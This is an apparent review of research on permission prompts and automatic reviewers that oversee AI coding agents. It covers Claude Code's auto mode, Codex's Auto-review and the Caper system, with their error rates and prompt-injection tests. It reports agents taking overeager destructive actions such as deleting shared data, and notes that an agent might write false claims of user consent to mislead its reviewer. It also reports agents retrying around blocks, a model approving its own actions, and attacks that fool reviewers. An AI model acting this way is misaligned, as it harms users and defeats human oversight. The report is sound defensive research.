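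Yan's experiment gives direct evidence that people sometimes approve actions they earlier said the assistant should never take. Before the scripted day, participants judged examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, a participant had said that the assistant should never take a particular overreach action, but the participant's own rule later produced a prompt for it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but treating the later click as the person's true preference requires a reason to discount the earlier answer.

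The same doubt applies to "don't ask again". A developer may save a rule because they trust the command or because they are tired of being asked about it. The harness can't distinguish between these reasons, and the rule has the same effect in both cases.

### Where the results agree

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers supervising an agent, distinguishes three kinds of oversight that people often confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check it, such as running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted. The evidence on permission prompts can be grouped in much the same way.

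| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and surveys (Salerno and colleagues, Wu and colleagues) | What developers believe they do, and their reasons | Whether their checks catch anything |
| Usage records (Anthropic) | What users approved, refused and saved | Whether those answers were right |
| A planted command (Anthropic) | Whether people refuse something known to be dangerous | How they behave with their own projects at stake |
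| A scripted day (Yan) | How a change of design affects what gets through | What developers do over months of real use |

The evidence is most consistent on the effect of repetition. The testers' refusals fell as prompts accumulated, a third of the developers in one survey noticed the same decline in themselves, and usage records show experienced users turning the prompts off. These sources have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

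The studies also agree that users' sense of control is a poor measure of their actual control. Yan's participants rated their control equally high under all three designs, although one design let through clearly more overreach than another.

How often people miss harmful requests is less certain. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment blocked 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of them were for overreach. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous shell command in a stream of ordinary ones. The judgments also differed in kind, since whether to buy travel insurance is partly a matter of taste. These results suggest that human review can work tolerably well when there are few decisions and their consequences are easy to understand, but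 long coding sessions seldom meet those conditions.

### Options for a better prompt

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. It sorts them by how the user states a rule, how the software converts the rule into a form it can apply, and how the software enforces it. A user might write a sentence in ordinary language, pick from fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", fill in a structured rule, or write code. Sentences take the least effort, but a model usually has to interpret them and may get them wrong. Structured rules leave less room for error but take more work to write.

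Michael and Roesner found three aims across the 21 proposals: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. No proposal achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and the lack of this option in the others is serious if people grant many permissions when they are tired or in a hurry.

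Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, including Codex and Claude Cowork. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or adjust. In the Claude chatbot, which is separate from Claude Code, a setting called "Needs approval" sometimes let the model approve its own actions without notifying the user. The model created an email draft this way. Codex was more open, with an explicit switch for its reviewer, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. Michael and Roesner did not test the designs on users, so their review can't show which design helps people refuse the right requests.

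The user studies suggest some changes to the prompt. Salerno and colleagues propose stating whether an action can be undone and keeping the strongest warnings for actions that can't. Yan proposes showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions will trigger a prompt. After a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could offer a rule that allows messages to that person alone, and continue to ask about new recipients. For reversible actions, the software could proceed after a short countdown unless the user cancels.

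Wu and colleagues asked developers in a survey what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, and more than half of those who answered called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. A prompt could make an agent's actions more visible by listing the files a command will change, as far as the harness can predict them.

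## Tests of automatic reviewers that replace the prompt

Fatigue doesn't affect an automatic reviewer, so it can review the five-hundredth command in a session as carefully as the first. The quality of its decisions depends on the information it receives, and it can only stop actions that reach it. Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about what information their reviewers receive and which actions they review.

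### How auto mode reaches a decision

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent proposes a shell command that deletes several branches on a shared server. The command goes to the reviewer because no saved rule covers it. Reads skip review. Most edits inside the workspace also skip it, because Anthropic reasons that users can inspect and undo them through version control. Edits to protected paths go to the reviewer even if an allow rule matches.

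The reviewer, by default Claude Sonnet 5 in late 2026, is first told to give a one-word verdict and to block when in doubt. If it answers "allow", the command runs. If it answers "block", it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before answering, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the fast first check, so Claude Code rarely waits for the slower second one.

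The reviewer follows a written policy, which had more than twenty rules in March 2026. These included rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. If an action matches a rule, the reviewer looks for an exception and then for the user's consent. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't count as consent to a mass deletion on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local copies. The user can give consent afterwards, but according to Anthropic's documentation the message must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite.

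The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, because an agent trying to finish a task might write "the user implicitly approved this", which could mislead the reviewer. It also removes the output of tools, where most hostile text arrives. If a planted file tells the agent to upload the project's secrets, the reviewer receives the agent's attempt to upload them, which the user didn't ask for, but not the text of the file.

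Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other combinations of information. When the reviewer also received the explanations and tool output, it became worse at judging overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. With the chosen design, if the agent asks to cancel a particular job on a shared cluster, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list or guessed its name. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few of the missing facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer.

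The reviewer doesn't receive files, web pages or command output. A separate scan on Anthropic's servers checks these for text that looks like a prompt injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads them. The scan doesn't remove the suspicious text, so the agent may still follow it.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Unattended runs have no user to ask, so Claude Code originally ended them at that point, but by late 2026 it skipped the blocked action and continued.

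### What Codex does differently

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that makes fewer decisions and has more information for each. Codex's sandbox already limits ordinary commands, so the reviewer mainly handles requests to go beyond the sandbox.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | Most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the workspace | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools and websites |
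| Does it receive tool output? | No | Yes |
| Does it receive the agent's explanations? | No | Yes, but not the agent's hidden reasoning |
| Can it look things up? | No, though Claude Code supplies a few facts | Yes, without changing anything |
| What happens after repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

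Codex's reviewer can use tool output to check who owns a job before the agent cancels it, but that output may also contain an attacker's text. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

A wrong approval also matters less in Codex than in Claude Code, because Codex keeps the agent's other commands inside the sandbox, while Claude Code's sandbox is off by default.

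### The first error rates

Anthropic published its first results on 25 March 2026. It tested the reviewer on ordinary tool calls from its employees, real overeager actions, and synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Test set | Error | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
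| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow check prevented about 810 wrongful blocks among the 10,000 ordinary calls, but it also led to more misses in the other two sets.

The 17% is the figure that matters most for accidents, and it rests on about nine misses. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

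(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, this gives an interval of roughly 9% to 30%, so the reviewer may miss anywhere from one overeager action in eleven to nearly one in three. For the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the interval is much narrower, about 4.4% to 7.3%.

Those intervals account only for chance. The set of 52 actions leaves out any harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast check, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases.

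In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix outweighed its benefits. Anthropic called auto mode a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully.

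Because a blocked agent can try again, the miss rate per action understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying. If the reviewer missed each attempt independently with probability 0.17, at least one of three attempts would get through with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent and Claude Code tells the agent not to work around a block.

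OpenAI's results from April look similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. The injection figure covers three types of attack and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to need blocking. The two companies used different test cases, so we can't tell from these numbers which reviewer is better.

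### People and the reviewer on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic reported how its automatic reviewer handled the dangerous commands that the company had planted in a test with 1,053 paid testers, who had no projects of their own at stake. The reported totals are enough to calculate the full comparison between the reviewer and the testers.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
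| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The reviewer did far better than people did, and the table suggests that a tired person would add little to it. If every command had needed approval from both the reviewer and a person, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

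Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted for this comparison. If the testers saw variations on a few, the 1,053 results are much weaker evidence about the reviewer than their number suggests. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer wrongly blocked commands in these sessions, which matters because a reviewer can always catch more by blocking more. Testing only "clearly dangerous" commands leaves out the cases the reviewer handled worst in March, where the danger was plain but the consent was ambiguous.

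Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted production data, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results are useful because they come from real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged in each mode.

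### Tests with attackers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

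Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen ones is better evidence that the improvement will last.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection for Anthropic in July. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode's reviewer, the same models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720. The test therefore provides very little evidence of what the reviewer adds, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it.

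Even with zero observed failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. That limit is 0.4% for 720 attempts, but these were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are hardly independent. Counting each scenario as one trial gives a limit of about 4%.

The same test is more informative about Codex. When the model GPT-5.6 Sol had full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% in Auto-review mode. Auto-review mode also keeps the sandbox, which may explain part of the drop. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

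The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model and didn't adapt to the models being tested. A real attacker can keep adjusting, as wunderwuzzi (2026) did in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. With auto mode on, wunderwuzzi reported success rates of 60% to 80% in a small number of trials against one of the three models. Even a small sample is enough to disprove the idea that such attacks almost never work, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter one.

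Willison thinks no version of auto mode could handle a case in which a project's documentation lists installing a malicious package as a normal step before running the tests. The command looks like what the user asked for, and the harm is inside the package.

### Ambiguous requests and edits that skip review

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed independent test, and it concerns accidents. It gave Claude Code 128 everyday engineering requests, such as cancelling an old job or deleting old files. Each simulated system also contained similar items that belonged to other people or lay outside the request. A fixed policy determined exactly which items the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 were unsafe.

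Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe changes (81.0%). The agent made 51 of the 142 with its file-editing tools, inside the workspace, where no review takes place. The reviewer examined the other 91 and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it examined.

Let *s* be the share of unsafe actions that reach the reviewer and *q* the share of those that it misses. The share that auto mode stops is then

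*C* = *s*(1 − *q*)

Here *s* = 91/142 and *q* = 64/91, so *C* is 19%. A perfect reviewer, with *q* = 0, would have stopped only 64%.

The 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic used actions from its employees' ordinary work. The reviewer was also at a particular disadvantage in Ji and colleagues' test, because tool output often shows who owns a job and auto mode withholds that output from the reviewer.

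The unreviewed edits partly reflect how the test was built. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the local list that represented them, and the test counted this as a deletion. On a real system, changing such a list often wouldn't delete anything. But some projects contain files that control live services. Anthropic argues that version control can undo an edit, but in those projects the edit could affect the service before anyone undoes it.

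Overall, the agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks. Anthropic's current documentation lists specific blocks for several of these situations, including commands on a shared cluster that affect more than the job the user named, so auto mode might do better if the test were repeated.

### Approval by consequence

A reviewer that judges only a command's text shares the main weakness of permission rules. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the project, but in some projects the first step could also delete the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose running the command first and then deciding whether to approve it.

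Their system, Caper, copies the agent's container before running the command with the network off and recording what happens. From tens of kilobytes of raw records, it extracts a short report of the files that changed, the secrets the command read and the connections it attempted. A model then compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the copy and gives the agent a reason.

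Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, SABER, and on 102 tasks in which the user asks for a tool that secretly destroys a file. Each of the 102 is paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command.

| | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in hidden-harm tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
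| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in its own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows are the fairest to compare because the harness, agent and reviewing model were the same in both. But the reviewing model came from OpenAI and the agent from another company, so the auto mode row doesn't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. The large gap on hidden harm is probably due more to the information the reviewers had than to the choice of model, since the command text is identical in each pair of twins.

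Predicting a command's effects worked less well than observing them. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it refers to, harm fell to 3.9% of the hidden-harm tasks, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because the predictions left it unsure. When it had the observed effects, it could tell the harmful tasks from their harmless twins.

The method is fast enough to use. A decision took about three seconds, much the same as without the report, and the trial run added half a second. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it has to keep the network off or imitate it, but many real commands need a real server. A malicious program could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful during it, or delay its harm until later. None of the benchmark tasks included an attacker who tried this.

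### The case for keeping a person

Wang and colleagues argue that security decisions about agents require people. An automatic reviewer compares each action with what the user wanted, but it has to infer this mainly from a request such as "fix this bug", which leaves most of the limits unstated. Only the user knows some of the missing information, such as which database a company could lose without serious harm, so a better model can't supply it. By contrast, a user who writes "allow reading in this folder" has stated a limit that a program can check without guessing.

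They add that a judging model can itself be attacked. If planted text can mislead the agent, similar text may mislead the model that guards it, and making both models more capable doesn't remove this circularity. Finally, they note that none of the 21 products in their April survey relied on a model to infer the user's intent and judge actions against it.

The argument from practice has become weaker. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had already introduced the feature as a research preview in March, OpenAI released Auto-review in April, and by the autumn automatic review was the default or recommended mode in Claude Code and Cursor. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to new sessions in most of its Claude apps. Companies evidently no longer think a person must approve each action.

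The point about missing information has much better support. Anthropic's analysis of its misses and Ji and colleagues' tests with ambiguous requests both show reviewers failing where the user's wishes were unclear. But this doesn't favour the permission prompt, which did little good when the testers had the final say. It seems to help when people state their wishes while they are thinking about them, for instance by naming the exact branch to delete or by writing a deny rule. Auto mode treats "don't push" in the conversation as a reason to block a push, but it can lose that instruction when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must always apply.

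The circularity is partial. Anthropic removes an attacker's easiest route to its reviewer by withholding tool output, but an attacker who controls the agent can still influence the text of the commands that the reviewer reads. Wang and colleagues themselves want models to assist people by drafting rules or pointing out ambiguities before work starts. They respond to the complaint that people can't keep up with the prompts by calling for better-designed ones, as was done with browser warnings. Better design may be the right answer, but the gains measured so far have come from automatic reviewers.

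### Who asks the reviewer

A better verdict has no effect if the harness on the developer's machine doesn't request it or doesn't enforce it. In the formula above, research on reviewers improves *q*, while the harness determines *s*. If a modified harness sends nothing for review, *s* = 0 and the reviewer's quality doesn't matter.

In late 2026 Anthropic began moving the review onto its own servers, where the check is part of the same exchange that produces the agent's next action. Commands run on the laptop therefore cannot alter the verdict. If the server reviews a session but returns no verdict for an action, Claude Code refuses the action. But Claude Code still decides locally which actions need review and enforces the verdicts. An environment variable set before launch turns off the server's review, and Claude Code then sends its own requests to a reviewing model.

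The reviewer's policy also forbids the agent to change its own permissions, which helps protect the settings that govern the reviewer. This works as long as the reviewer recognises the attempt. If it approves a test command and the tests contain hostile code, that code can rewrite those settings unless a sandbox stops it. One miss can therefore lower *s* for every later action, and an evaluation that treats each decision separately would not detect this.
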